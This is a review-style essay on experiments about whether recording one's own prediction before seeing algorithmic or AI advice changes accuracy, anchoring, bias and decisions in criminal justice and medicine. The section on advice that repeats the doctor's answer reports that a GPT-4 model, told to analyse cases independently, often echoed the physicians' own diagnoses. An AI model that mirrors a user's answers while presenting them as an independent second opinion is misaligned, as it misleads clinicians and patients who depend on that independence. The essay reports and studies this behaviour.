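Green and Chen's most surprising result is that provisional forecasts scored 0.772, while forecasts from the group that never saw the tool's estimates scored 0.750. Both groups were doing the same task, since people making provisional forecasts had not yet seen the estimate for that defendant. About two-thirds of the prediction-first group's advantage over people without the tool came before they saw the estimate.

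Green and Chen think participants learned from the tool. After each forecast, participants saw how far they were from the tool's estimate and could use that to adjust their next forecast. In line with this, provisional forecasts about defendants improved over the 40 cases, and those about loans improved sharply after the first case.

Three years later, a second experiment on the same 300 defendants gave more evidence of learning. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, had 220 people predict first and then see the tool's estimate, while 258 worked without it. Each person judged 50 defendants. The final forecasts of the first group scored 0.770, against 0.719 for people on their own. The first group's provisional forecasts were at least as accurate as the tool's estimate in 58% of cases, compared with 52% for people who never saw it. The distribution of these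 provisional forecasts was also much closer to that of the tool's estimates. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.32 for the first group and 0.92 for people without the tool. The main experiment had no group that saw the estimate before predicting, so it supports the idea that people learn from the tool but does not test the order again.

Learning could explain why the two experiments on order had different results for accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues told all participants at the start that 42% of offenders were rearrested, and both groups practiced on 14 cases with feedback before they used the tool. Everyone therefore had access to the most useful lesson, how common rearrest is. Participants showed no sign of improving with practice. They were right 57.7% of the time on the first seven offenders and 57.3% on the next seven, and their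 later provisional answers were no better.

This explanation is incomplete, because the advice-first group in the 2019 experiment also saw 40 estimates and could have learned from them. Perhaps people learn more when they have their own number to compare with the tool's. To check this, researchers would need to give both groups some final cases without the tool. Fogliato and colleagues added one last offender for everyone and found no substantial difference between the groups, but participants could see the tool's estimate for that case.

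How much a court would benefit from this learning would depend on what the judge already knows. Judges rarely find out what happened to everyone they sentenced, so a record of their own estimates next to the tool's might teach them something about the general level of risk. It would also make their later provisional estimates less independent of the tool. If a judge has learned over 200 cases to estimate risk as the tool does, writing down her own estimate before seeing the tool's gives her less of a second opinion in case 201 than it did in case 1.

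### Closer to the tool after predicting first

Fogliato and colleagues expected the advice-first group to anchor on the tool's estimates and so end closer to them, but the prediction-first group ended closer. Its final estimates were on average 13.3 points from the tool's, compared with 16.1 points in the advice-first group, and the medians were 8 and 11. Before seeing the tool's estimates, the prediction-first group had been 18.8 points away. Seeing the tool's estimate first therefore brought people closer to it than they would have been on their own, but seeing it after making a prediction brought them closer still.

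They had seen the same pattern in a pilot with 50 people, who received a flat $10 and chose from ten ranges of risk instead of giving exact percentages. The distances there were 9 and 12 points. The main analysis overstates the certainty of the result because it treats one person's 25 estimates as if they came from 25 different people. But the result has other support, since Rader and colleagues found the same pattern when people guessed strangers' ages.

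In the main experiment, however, the final yes-or-no answers differed from the tool's equally often in both groups, at 34.6%. In the pilot, people who predicted first disagreed with the tool slightly more often, at 32% against 27%. If a court records only whether the defendant counts as high-risk, the main experiment gives no reason to think the order would change that record.

Moving closer to the tool and becoming more accurate may be the same effect measured on two scales. Suppose the tool's percentages are right on average and people's departures from them carry no extra information. An estimate that differs from the tool's by *d* then has an expected squared error *d*² larger than the tool's. At 16.1 points, *d*² is 0.026, and at 13.3 points it is 0.018. The difference of 0.008 happens to match the advantage that Green and Chen measured for defendants in 2019. The calculation is rough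 because distances vary between cases and squaring gives large ones more weight, but it shows that a three-point move toward a sound tool could produce a gain of that size while leaving yes-or-no accuracy unchanged. Green and Chen also report that groups whose forecasts matched the tool's more often had higher scores, so their prediction-first group may well have ended closer to the tool too.

Neither advice-first condition strictly tested the effect of seeing the tool's estimate early. In the 2021 experiment, the estimate was the last line of the description, after the offender's age, charge and criminal record. A participant who read from top to bottom had all the facts before reaching it, so it would be a weaker anchor than a score printed on the cover of a file. Some people also choose to make their own judgment before looking at the estimate. One of Green and Chen's participants wrote,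 "I tried not to look at it until I came to my own conclusion." If many people in the advice-first groups did this, the two orders differed less in practice than intended, and the experiments would understate the effect of order.

### How often people give up a first answer

People in the prediction-first group of Fogliato and colleagues gave the tool an average weight of 0.37, somewhat more than the 0.2 to 0.3 that people usually give human advisers. About 6% of participants adopted the tool's number every time, 7% never changed their own, and 11% always moved halfway to it. Participants gave the tool more weight when its number was above their own estimate (0.45) than when it was below (0.33), even though their estimates tended to be too high and more often needed lowering.

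The same people changed only 10.2% of their yes-or-no answers, and about a third of those changes moved away from the tool's answer. Agreement with the tool rose only from 61.7% to 65.4%.

One reason for the small rise is that only a third of the participants consistently treated 50% as the line between predicting rearrest and not. When participants put the chance of rearrest below 50%, they still predicted rearrest about a quarter of the time. The researchers used a 50% cut-off to turn the tool's percentage into a yes or no, but participants saw only the percentage, so a person who read "45%" may have taken it as support for a yes.

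Grgić-Hlača and colleagues removed this ambiguity by showing participants the tool's yes-or-no prediction. The 103 participants, most of whom had served on a jury, each predicted whether 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would be rearrested. They then saw the tool's predictions and a reminder that it was right 68% of the time, and answered again with their first answer still in view. They changed 390 of their 5,150 first answers, 340 of them toward the tool's prediction. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%.

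The tool's prediction differed from participants' first answer 1,458 times, and they changed their answer in 23% of those cases. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, the figure was about 18%. The two experiments had different participants, tools and displays, but in both, people who had already answered yes or no kept that answer roughly four times out of five when the tool's prediction differed.

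Whether people seem to respond more to advice that a defendant will reoffend or to advice that he won't depends on the denominator. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people respond more to advice that he won't, since they changed 8.45% of their answers after that advice and 5.7% after the opposite advice. But people had disagreed with predictions of no reoffending far more often to begin with. Seeing the advice reduced those disagreements by 18%, from 1,149 to 939, and reduced disagreements with predictions of reoffending by 26%, from 309 to 229. As a share of initial disagreements, the shift was slightly larger for predictions of reoffending. Fogliato and colleagues found a much larger gap in the same direction. People who disagreed with the tool switched to its answer 50% of the time when it predicted rearrest and 15% when it didn't, although the hidden cut-off makes these figures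 hard to interpret.

In follow-up studies, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tried to make people more responsive to the machine's advice. They told some participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended, and started others on a run of cases in which the machine was mostly right or mostly wrong. Neither change made a detectable difference, though with only 20 people in each condition, the studies could have missed modest effects. In Green and Chen's experiment, feedback worsened predictions about defendants, lowering their score to 0.751. After the first outcome, many participants began answering 0% or 100%, as if they were being graded on a yes-or-no answer, and they matched the tool far less often.

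Paying participants for correct answers also didn't make them follow the machine more, but paying them to follow it did. Some participants earned ten pence whenever they agreed with the machine, whether or not it was right. They earned a larger amount if they departed from it correctly and lost a larger amount if they departed from it wrongly. The share of answers they changed rose from about 8% to between 14% and 16%. When a wrong departure cost 50 pence, accuracy reached 64.5%, compared with 61.6% without any bonus. A rule that requires judges to justify each departure from a tool may create similar pressure, whether they make their own prediction before or after seeing its score.

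People who predict before seeing a tool's estimate can still rely on it heavily, and how much they rely on it can vary a great deal. In other groups of the 2022 experiment, participants again predicted first but then saw the tool's estimate only for some defendants. A second program used each participant's forecast to select cases where the tool's was likely to be better. Noti and Chen found that these participants moved about 81% of the way to the estimates they saw, compared with 32% for those who saw one every time. Their final forecasts were better, scoring 0.781 against 0.770. When the cases were chosen at random, participants still moved 77% of the way but scored only 0.755. People may pay more attention to advice that comes occasionally than to advice that comes every time.

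### A second look and a visible gap

People in the prediction-first groups also made two predictions for each case, the second after seeing the tool's estimate, while people in the advice-first groups made only one. Some of the benefit might come from looking at the case a second time rather than from the tool. None of the three experiments included a group that predicted, reread the case and predicted again without advice.

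People sometimes changed their answer even when the tool agreed with it, which gives a rough idea of how much reconsidering alone affects answers. Participants in the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues changed only 1.4% of the answers that matched the tool's prediction. The figure was 5.2% in the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, where people could not see the tool's yes-or-no prediction. Most changes were toward the tool's prediction, so reconsidering alone is unlikely to explain why people ended up closer to it, though it could explain part of the small gain in accuracy.

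The information on the screen may have mattered more. When participants in the 2021 experiment revised their predictions, they saw the tool's estimate and a reminder of their own. Someone who had predicted 70% and now saw 45% could see the 25-point gap and had to decide how to respond. Someone in the advice-first group had only a vague impression to compare with the 45%, and may not have noticed any disagreement.

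Participants' own accounts are consistent with this. Those who predicted first said they had revised their percentage estimates in 58.9% of cases, compared with 35.7% in the advice-first group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that writing down an estimate made people more aware of the tool's influence. The two figures are hard to compare, though, because the advice-first group had no earlier estimate to revise and must have interpreted the question differently. Both groups said they had revised about a third of their yes-or-no answers, but the prediction-first group had actually changed only a tenth.

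Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that people want to show they are doing the work themselves. Someone who has already given an estimate has shown this and can accept the tool's number without embarrassment, whereas someone who sees the number first may move away from it to avoid seeming to copy. Another possible explanation is that people begin to trust the tool when they see it come close to their own answers. There is little support for this, since 79.3% of the prediction-first group and 76.5% of the advice-first group said they trusted the tool, and the difference was not significant. The wish to show independence remains untested, but it might be stronger in judges, whose job includes exercising their own judgment, than in online workers.

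### Judgments made in ten seconds

Participants in the 2021 experiment spent an average of 15 seconds on each assessment, and half the assessments took 10 seconds or less. Predicting before seeing the risk score lengthened the whole task from 11.4 to 14.9 minutes, or about 8 seconds for each of the 25 offenders, during which participants had to give a second pair of answers.

The lack of anchoring doesn't seem to be due to hasty answers. Fogliato and colleagues still found no anchoring when they excluded predictions made in under 3, 5 or 10 seconds. Correct answers were also no slower on average than wrong ones. But the time cutoffs only separate very quick judgments from fairly quick ones.

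People can probably give up a prediction easily if they made it in ten seconds. A judge who has read a presentence report and listened to both lawyers would probably discount the tool more. Fogliato and colleagues would not be surprised if judges revised their risk estimates in much the same way as the public, but they also suspect that judges overrate their own ability to predict and might therefore rely less on the tool. Their experiment can't settle which is right, because it shows only that people with weakly held views can end up closer to a tool's estimate after predicting first, and judges may hold much stronger views.

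### Choosing which estimates to trust

Predicting first did not help people recognize the tool's mistakes. Participants in all of Green and Chen's groups were unable to judge how accurate the tool had been on the defendants they saw. In the prediction-first group, those who had seen the tool do worse rated it slightly more highly. The advice-first group gave the tool's better estimates less weight than its worse ones. Predicting first removed this pattern, but it didn't lead people to give better estimates more weight.

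Some good forecasts got worse after people saw the tool's forecast. Noti and Chen reanalyzed the prediction-first data from 2019 and found that the person's provisional forecast was closer to the outcome than the tool's in 36% of cases. In about a third of those cases, or nearly 12% of all forecasts, the final forecast was worse than the provisional one. Some of these people were probably just lucky the first time, since a reckless forecast of 0% is closer to the outcome than a careful one of 30% whenever the defendant isn't rearrested.

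Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found a more hopeful sign. Their participants disagreed with the machine's answer more often when the defendant's COMPAS score was near the middle of its scale, where a prediction is least certain, even though they never saw that score. They may have sensed that the answer was less reliable in these cases. Or the facts may have been mixed, leading people to disagree more with both the machine's answer and one another.

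The order may also affect how fairly people use the tool. Green and Chen found that when the tool's estimate was higher than people's own, the advice-first group gave it a weight of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, so it raised estimates mainly for Black defendants. The gap between the two weights was 0.38 in this group and 0.07 in the prediction-first group.

Part of that reduction could come from how it was measured. For people who predicted first, Green and Chen measured movement from each person's own provisional forecast, which might already have been higher for Black defendants. For everyone else, they had to use the average forecast of the group without the tool. A second measure, the difference between final forecasts and the tool's estimates, avoids this problem. That difference was 2.3 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants in the advice-first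 group, and 0.6 points higher in the prediction-first group. So predicting first probably did reduce the disparity, though by less than the first measure suggests.

Fogliato and colleagues looked for the same bias but found that the tool had about the same influence on estimates for Black and white offenders. Their tool used race as an input because versions without it overestimated the risk for white offenders relative to Black offenders. The 2019 tool left race out, so participants who thought race was relevant had more reason to adjust its estimates. That could explain why the results differ, but no one has tested this by varying the tool and the order together.

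## Experiments with wrong advice, and with advice that changes what people weigh

Predicting before seeing a tool's advice could change how people respond to its mistakes without changing their average accuracy. Suppose a tool is wrong in one case out of three, and predicting first makes people 10 percentage points more accurate when it is wrong and 5 points less accurate when it is right. Since the tool is right twice as often as it is wrong, the gain and the loss cancel, but people misjudge different defendants. Researchers can look for this effect by choosing cases with a clear answer and making the advice wrong in some of them.

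Measures of accuracy also don't cover how people use their risk estimates. A score might lead a judge to give more weight to risk and less to the other aims of sentencing, even if her estimate of the risk is as accurate as before.

### Wrong advice about guilt

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which laypeople judged how likely defendants were to be guilty. The researchers modelled the task on RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia, where officials see the tool's rating and then confirm or modify it. They asked about guilt because they thought non-experts would find it easier to judge a past act than to predict a future one.

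In the smaller experiment, 150 people in Spain each judged three cases (a homicide, a threat and a trespass). Each case came with seven witness statements that all pointed the same way. Participants also saw a rating of "high" or "low" probability of guilt, supposedly from an AI system. The researchers had made up the ratings to match the statements in the first two cases and contradict them in the third. They didn't tell participants how accurate the system was.

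Everyone answered twice per case. The 76 people in the advice-first group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment on a screen without the rating. The 74 people in the prediction-first group gave their own judgment, then saw the rating and confirmed or modified it. The possible answers were high, medium and low, and "medium" always counted as wrong.

When the AI was wrong, 66.2% of the prediction-first group gave an accurate judgment of their own, compared with 36.8% of the advice-first group. In the two cases where it was right, 35.1% of the prediction-first group judged both accurately, compared with 63.2% of the advice-first group. If we treat the two answers as independent, that is roughly 59% and 79% per case. Seeing the rating first therefore lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points when the AI was wrong and raised it by about 20 when it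 was right. Over all three cases, the advice-first group was slightly more accurate.

For the larger experiment, the researchers registered their plan in advance and recruited 260 Spanish speakers, mostly from Mexico and Spain. Each participant judged nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three of them. The researchers dropped the more ambiguous witness statements and asked participants for their own judgments on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant a high probability of guilt.

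| Witness statements point to | AI's rating | Average own judgment, prediction-first | Average own judgment, advice-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| innocence | wrong | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| guilt | wrong | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| innocence | right | 18.9 | 16.9 |
| guilt | right | 77.8 | 81.3 |

People who had seen a wrong rating were 9 or 10 points further from the answer the statements supported. Correct ratings moved people 2 to 3.5 points in the right direction, though neither difference was statistically significant on its own. Agudo and colleagues conclude that incorrect support does harm and that correct support may help less than it seems to.

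But people may have been giving the AI about the same weight in every case. If "low" means 0 and "high" means 100, someone who starts at 18 is much further from a wrong rating of "high" than from a correct rating of "low". On that scale, the four differences in the table correspond to weights of 0.12, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.16. Correct advice could help only a little because the cases were easy. It could help much more in court, where the judge often doesn't know the answer.

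### Final answers after the wrong advice

These comparisons are between people who had seen the AI's rating and people who hadn't yet. They show that wrong ratings affect judgment, but the final answer is the one that affects a defendant, and both groups have seen the rating by the time they give it.

In the three-case experiment, the prediction-first group's accuracy on the wrong-advice case fell from 66.2% to 43.2% once they saw the rating. The advice-first group scored 34.2% at the same step, when they confirmed or modified the rating. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. In the nine-case experiment, 31.3% of the prediction-first group and 29.5% of the advice-first group were right in all three wrong-advice cases with the rating in view. The prediction-first group's early judgments were better, but there is no clear evidence that their final ones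 were.

In the three-case experiment, only 10 people in the prediction-first group and 15 in the advice-first group accepted the AI's mistaken rating. The published counts imply that another 32 and 35 people, respectively, chose "medium", so most of those marked wrong had become unsure. Choosing "medium" may have been sensible for someone who didn't know how reliable the AI was, but it would still matter to a defendant whom the judge had been about to rate as low.

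Officials who use RisCanvi disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to a figure that Agudo and colleagues cite. That looks like far more deference than the experiments found, though agreement alone doesn't show that officials deferred.

The screen may have made it harder for people in the prediction-first group to keep their first answer. They chose whether to confirm or modify the AI's rating, so the AI's answer was the default and they had to take an extra step to restore their own. More of them might have kept their first answer if it had been the default, but the experiments didn't vary the default.

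People who predicted first did better in other experiments with planted errors. When Rader and colleagues gave people badly wrong advice about strangers' ages, those who had guessed first ended up more accurate. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in which people tried to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. When the AI was wrong, participants who had answered before seeing its advice did better and followed it less than those who saw it at the start, though some still followed it.

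In the experiments on guilt, each person saw only one wrong rating from the AI in the smaller experiment and three in the larger. The smaller experiment always put the wrong rating last, after two correct ones that may have built up trust. The planted errors were also obvious, because its ratings contradicted every witness. An error in a real risk score might be harder to resist, because the case file often contains something to support either view.

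Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person judge first, the AI give a second opinion, and a third party settle any disagreement. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also favors combining separate human and machine judgments. It tests the idea partly on 1,983 cases from Fogliato and colleagues' data, in which people made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's advice.

### Raising and lowering COMPAS scores

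One of the earlier tests of anchoring that Fogliato and colleagues cite used COMPAS scores. The researchers asked 225 online workers to judge 40 defendants from Broward County, Florida. A third of the workers saw only a short profile, a third also saw the defendant's real COMPAS score, and a third saw the score with a written warning. The workers rated each defendant's risk and predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years.

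The score did not make people more accurate. Their predictions were right 54.2% of the time without it and 51.0% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. COMPAS was right 65% of the time.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers lowered each defendant's score by three points for one group and raised it by three for another, within the limits of the scale. The group that saw the lowered scores gave the 40 defendants an average risk rating of 3.88, while the group that saw the raised scores gave the same defendants an average of 5.96.

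These results are compatible, because a score can influence people without making them more accurate. Suppose everyone moves their rating 35% of the way toward the score. Real scores are above some people's ratings and below others', so many of the movements cancel out on average, and most are too small to change a yes-or-no prediction. But lowering every score by three points lowers ratings by about one point, and raising every score by three raises ratings by about one. The two groups would end up 0.35 × 6 = 2.1 points apart, close to the actual gap of 2.08. With only 75 people in each of the original groups, the researchers could also have missed a modest effect on accuracy.

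In the follow-up, an error of three points in the score moved people's ratings by about one point, which shows that a tool's mistake can carry over into human judgment. The study doesn't show whether predicting first would have reduced this effect, because everyone saw the score together with the profile and nobody recorded a provisional judgment. It also can't distinguish anchoring from reasonable trust, because participants couldn't have known that the researchers had changed the scores.

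### Warnings about the tool

The written warning followed *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court required courts to attach cautions to risk scores used at sentencing. Participants read that some studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classified minority offenders as higher risk. Those who read the warning were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 51.0% for those who saw the score alone, a difference that could again be due to chance. The researchers didn't show the warning with the altered scores, so they couldn't tell whether it reduced the influence of a misleading score.

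*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the court's warnings more thoroughly. According to a summary by the legal research network Max Planck Law, 878 Americans with jury experience judged fifty past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed their estimates of the chance of reoffending and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Using plainer language or telling people how inaccurate the machine's predictions were made no real difference.

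Engel and Grgić-Hlača also varied whether participants made a decision before seeing the machine's prediction. The warnings did not change bail decisions in either case, so there is no sign that judges who decide first would make better use of a warning.

Combining strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers did get people to follow the advice less. But participants became more reluctant to follow it when it was closer to the truth. For a court, this is worse than no effect, because a good warning would make judges more skeptical particularly when the tool is wrong.

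### How a score changes the weight of risk

The warnings changed people's estimates of risk without changing their decisions. A score might also change a decision even when the estimate stays the same. Suppose a judge detains more defendants after a court introduces risk scores. She may now think the defendants are more dangerous, or she may think they are as dangerous as before but give more weight to danger and less to the harm of jailing someone before trial.

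Decisions alone can't show whether advice changed people's estimates of the risk, the importance they gave it, or both. In an earlier experiment, 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one when they saw a risk assessment. Either change, or both, could explain this result.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen designed an experiment to separate the effect of advice on people's risk estimates from its effect on how they weigh risk. They recruited 2,140 laypeople online. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, and the others considered applicants for government home-improvement loans. In each setting, some participants saw a risk score and some didn't. In both groups, a quarter estimated the risk for 40 people, and the rest made 30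 decisions about whether to detain a defendant or reject a loan.

The researchers matched each participant's decision with the average risk estimate that other participants gave for the same defendant. If the participant had seen the score when deciding, the researchers used estimates from people who had also seen it. Asking each participant for both an estimate and a decision would have measured that person's view of the risk directly. The researchers chose not to do this because asking for an estimate would have made people think about risk, whether or not they saw a score.

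For defendants, the score raised the accuracy of people's estimates from 0.72 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It also strengthened the link between estimated risk and detention. Each ten-point rise in estimated risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it.

In the fitted model, when participants estimated a defendant's risk at 30%, their chance of detaining the defendant fell from about 28% without the score to about 22% with it. At an estimated risk of 60%, it rose from about 70% to about 79%. The score made participants more lenient toward defendants whose risk they estimated at below about 42%, and harsher toward those above that level.

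Green and Chen then used simulations to estimate that this change in weighing reduced detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, widening the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 points. No legislature or court had decided to change how much risk matters, though a judge might welcome the lower detention rate that would result.

The effect on loans was different. Seeing the score lowered people's average estimate of the risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%. Yet they rejected 23.1% of applications, about the same as the 22.1% rejected by people who saw no score. When people estimated the risk at 30%, seeing the score raised the chance that they would reject the application from 8.7% to 18.8%. The simulations suggest that rejections would have fallen to 14.9% if the score had changed only people's estimates.

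Participants didn't seem to notice any of this. Those who made decisions with a score expressed less support for basing such decisions on risk than those who had no score.

Both results could have other explanations. Without a score, one participant might have estimated a defendant's risk at 20% and another at 60%, so their average of 40% would describe neither well. A score brings people's estimates closer together, so the average better reflects what each person thinks. Decisions would then follow the average more closely even if nobody cared more about risk. Green and Chen say their data rule out the score merely making people more confident in their estimates, but that is a slightly different explanation. In the loan experiment, some people may have wanted to reject roughly the riskiest fifth of applicants, whatever the percentages were.

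### Risk predictions and real sentences

Fogliato and colleagues had records of real sentences for the Pennsylvania offenders in their study, so they could compare judges' decisions with predictions of rearrest. The range recommended by the state's sentencing guidelines depends mainly on two scores, for the gravity of the offense and for the offender's criminal record. Judges may depart from that range, but they must explain why in writing.

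Among offenders with the same criminal record score, a one-step rise in offense gravity was associated with 63% higher odds of incarceration, but only 5% higher odds that a participant would predict rearrest and about 8% higher odds that the tool would. If incarceration and a participant's prediction of rearrest each started at a 50% chance, a five-step rise would bring the chance of incarceration to about 92% and the chance of a rearrest prediction to only about 56%.

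The contrast is clearer for drug offenses. Judges incarcerated 68% of the people charged with drug felonies and 21% of those charged with drug misdemeanors, but police later rearrested almost the same share of each group, 47% and 45%. The participants predicted rearrest for 66% of the felony group and 59% of the misdemeanor group. After the researchers adjusted the tool's cut-off so that it predicted rearrest as often as judges chose incarceration, it predicted rearrest less often for the felony group (43%) than for the misdemeanor group (52%).

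Prison might have prevented some rearrests among people convicted of felonies, and so hidden a real difference in risk. Fogliato and colleagues argue that prison probably doesn't reduce rearrest, and that even if it did, the gap in incarceration is too large for this to explain.

Judges clearly gave a lot of weight to something that a risk score barely measures. They may still have considered risk, since criminal record affects both the sentence and the chance of rearrest.

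Even in Green and Chen's bail experiment, where risk counts for more, decisions only loosely followed risk estimates. The score lowered the estimated risk for 54% of the defendants, but only 59.3% of those defendants became less likely to be detained.

### What a provisional risk estimate protects

Suppose the judge in the burglary case writes down a 60% chance of rearrest before she sees the score. The experiments on guilt suggest that this estimate will be better than one she would have made after seeing wrong advice, but they don't show that she will keep it once she sees the score.

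The judge's note of 60% also doesn't record how much the risk matters to her. She might see a score of 60%, keep her estimate, and still send the man to prison for longer because risk now seems more important than his chances of keeping a job. Her estimates before and after would be identical, so the score would appear to have had no effect.

A provisional sentence would reveal the change, because the judge would have to weigh risk against everything else before seeing the score. What the court asks for first might also matter. Green and Chen avoided asking the same people for estimates and decisions because they expected that asking for an estimate would draw attention to risk. If they are right, a court that asks for a risk estimate before every sentence could cause some of the shift it hopes to prevent. None of these experiments compared a provisional estimate with a provisional sentence,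 so we don't know how large that effect would be.

A recommendation can also change a decision by changing what the judge stands to lose. Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. One explanation that fits the results is that a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's recommendation faces less blame if the person is later arrested for violence. That protection could make her more lenient without changing her estimate of the risk.

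## Clinicians and other fields: who goes first, and what people do with disagreement

Online workers who spent ten seconds on a stranger's criminal record had little reason to defend their first answer. Doctors are more like judges, because they have years of training and are accountable for their decisions. Most experiments that vary the order of advice among trained professionals come from medicine, and their results conflict too. Radiologists who answered before seeing the advice mostly kept their answers. In one experiment, physicians who diagnosed first did better than those who saw the advice first, but in another they did no better.

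Medical researchers have also collected a lot of data on what people do when their judgment differs from a machine's. This matters for courts because a provisional judgment is of little use if the judge then handles a disagreement with the algorithm badly.

### Radiologists who kept their first answer

In the food experiment in *To trust or to think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), laypeople followed the AI's mistakes less often if they had answered first. The researchers call a step like this a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think about the problem before they can accept an answer. Other versions make people ask for the advice or wait while a slow program produces it. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), Lu, Wang and Yin point out that such features can raise under-reliance while lowering over-reliance.

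In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, to read 40 X-rays of dogs and decide which of 33 possible findings each one showed. (Riccardo Fogliato also led the 2021 rearrest experiment.) The AI gave a probability for every finding and flagged those at 60% or more. One group saw the X-ray and the AI's output together. The other group recorded their diagnoses first, then clicked a button to reveal the output and could revise. The correct answer for each image was the majority view of 10 to 13 experts who had labeled it, and the researchers deliberately included many images on which those experts disagreed.

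The advice-first group agreed with the AI more often, whether the AI was right or wrong. Radiologists in the prediction-first group rarely changed a diagnosis when the AI disagreed with it. This anchoring pattern didn't appear in the rearrest experiment, which tested for it. Predicting first didn't make the task longer, although other forcing functions had slowed people down in earlier research.

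The advice-first group followed the AI more closely, but this helped them only marginally, even though the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, because they also accepted some of its mistakes. For critical or life-threatening findings, seeing the advice first made very little difference. If judges behave the same way, the order would matter most in the routine cases that get the least attention.

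Fogliato and colleagues give several reasons why people might not revise a diagnosis. Reopening it takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption. They also cite research in which people who reversed a decision regretted it more, even though reversing had improved the outcome.

The experiment had only 19 participants, split between two orders, so one unusually trusting radiologist could shift a group's average. The answer form may also have hidden differences in accuracy. Every answer defaulted to "no", and only about 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who never touched the form would have been right about 93% of the time.

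Radiologists who made their own prediction first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they saw that they disagreed with the AI. Having judges record a view first may therefore not prompt a closer look at disagreements, even if it makes them visible.

### Physicians who diagnosed first

In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025) had physicians diagnose cases while thinking aloud. Some had no AI, some saw its advice together with the clinical information, and some saw the advice after giving their own diagnosis. This last group was the most accurate, and the group without AI was the least accurate.

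The researchers attribute this to more thorough reading of the clinical information and closer engagement with the AI's reasons. Physicians who diagnosed first were better at telling correct from incorrect advice and gained more from good advice that contradicted them. Laypeople in the rearrest experiments showed no such improvement. But thinking aloud may have made all the physicians more careful than usual, so a physician working silently might gain less from diagnosing first.

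Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found no such advantage. They gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Graders scored each answer out of 19 points for its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The 43 physicians in the prediction-first group averaged 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. The 27 in the advice-first group averaged 85%.

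The gap of three points could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favor of predicting first to 7.6 points in favor of seeing the advice first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a patient would notice, the advice-first group scored 8.9 points higher. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 3% of the time, but this was one of several secondary comparisons. The researchers also assigned whole sessions of up to five physicians to one order or the other, which makes accidental differences between the groups more likely.

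Unlike the radiologists, these physicians revised their answers. In the prediction-first group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after physicians saw the AI's output. Each case took about ten minutes. Diagnosing first added roughly one minute, or a minute and a half excluding six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions.

The results may differ partly because of how good the AI was. In the experiment by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored close to 90%, far above physicians working without it. Staying close to advice that good is rarely a mistake, so showing the advice first should work well. The form of the advice may also matter, since the radiologists saw only a probability and a flag, whereas the physicians in both experiments also saw reasons, which they could check against their own.

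Seniority may also make people resist late advice. *The Devil's Advocate*, which draws on a randomized experiment with 30 experienced physiatrists (doctors who specialize in rehabilitation), argues that late advice encourages doctors to compare it with their earlier judgment and makes a contradiction more obvious. This can threaten the identity of senior experts, whose standing depends on deciding for themselves. In the rearrest experiment, a visible gap between their own estimates and the tool's may have drawn laypeople toward the tool, but such a gap could make a senior professional defend her first answer. Judges seem more likely to react like senior doctors than like online workers.

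Clinicians who diagnose first can still be misled by bad advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists gave their own diagnosis before reviewing an AI's suggestions, but sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for an incorrect suggestion.

### Advice that repeats the doctor's answer

The physicians in the GPT-4 experiment who answered before seeing the model's advice may have received worse advice than the others, because they pasted their own answers into the system together with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyze the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it often didn't.

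Everett and colleagues compared the model's diagnoses with physicians' diagnoses in 58 cases, half from each group. When the model had seen the physician's answers, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it hadn't, they compared its list with the three diagnoses that a physician in the other group had given for the same case, and all three appeared in 3% of cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

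So the two groups differed in more than who went first. Physicians who went first got a second opinion that partly repeated their own, which would make them more confident without giving them much new information. They might have done better with an independent analysis. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) addresses the same problem, and its title indicates that clinicians' influence on the AI can help or harm. One of its prompts has the AI ask whether the clinician wants to share an assessment before it starts its own analysis.

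A conventional risk assessment instrument can't copy the judge in this way, because it calculates its score from fixed facts such as age and prior convictions. A language model that drafts sentencing reasons could, if the judge's provisional sentence appears anywhere in the text it receives. Writing down a view first would then protect the judge from the model's influence, but her view could influence what the model drafts.

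### What the pathologists' estimates show

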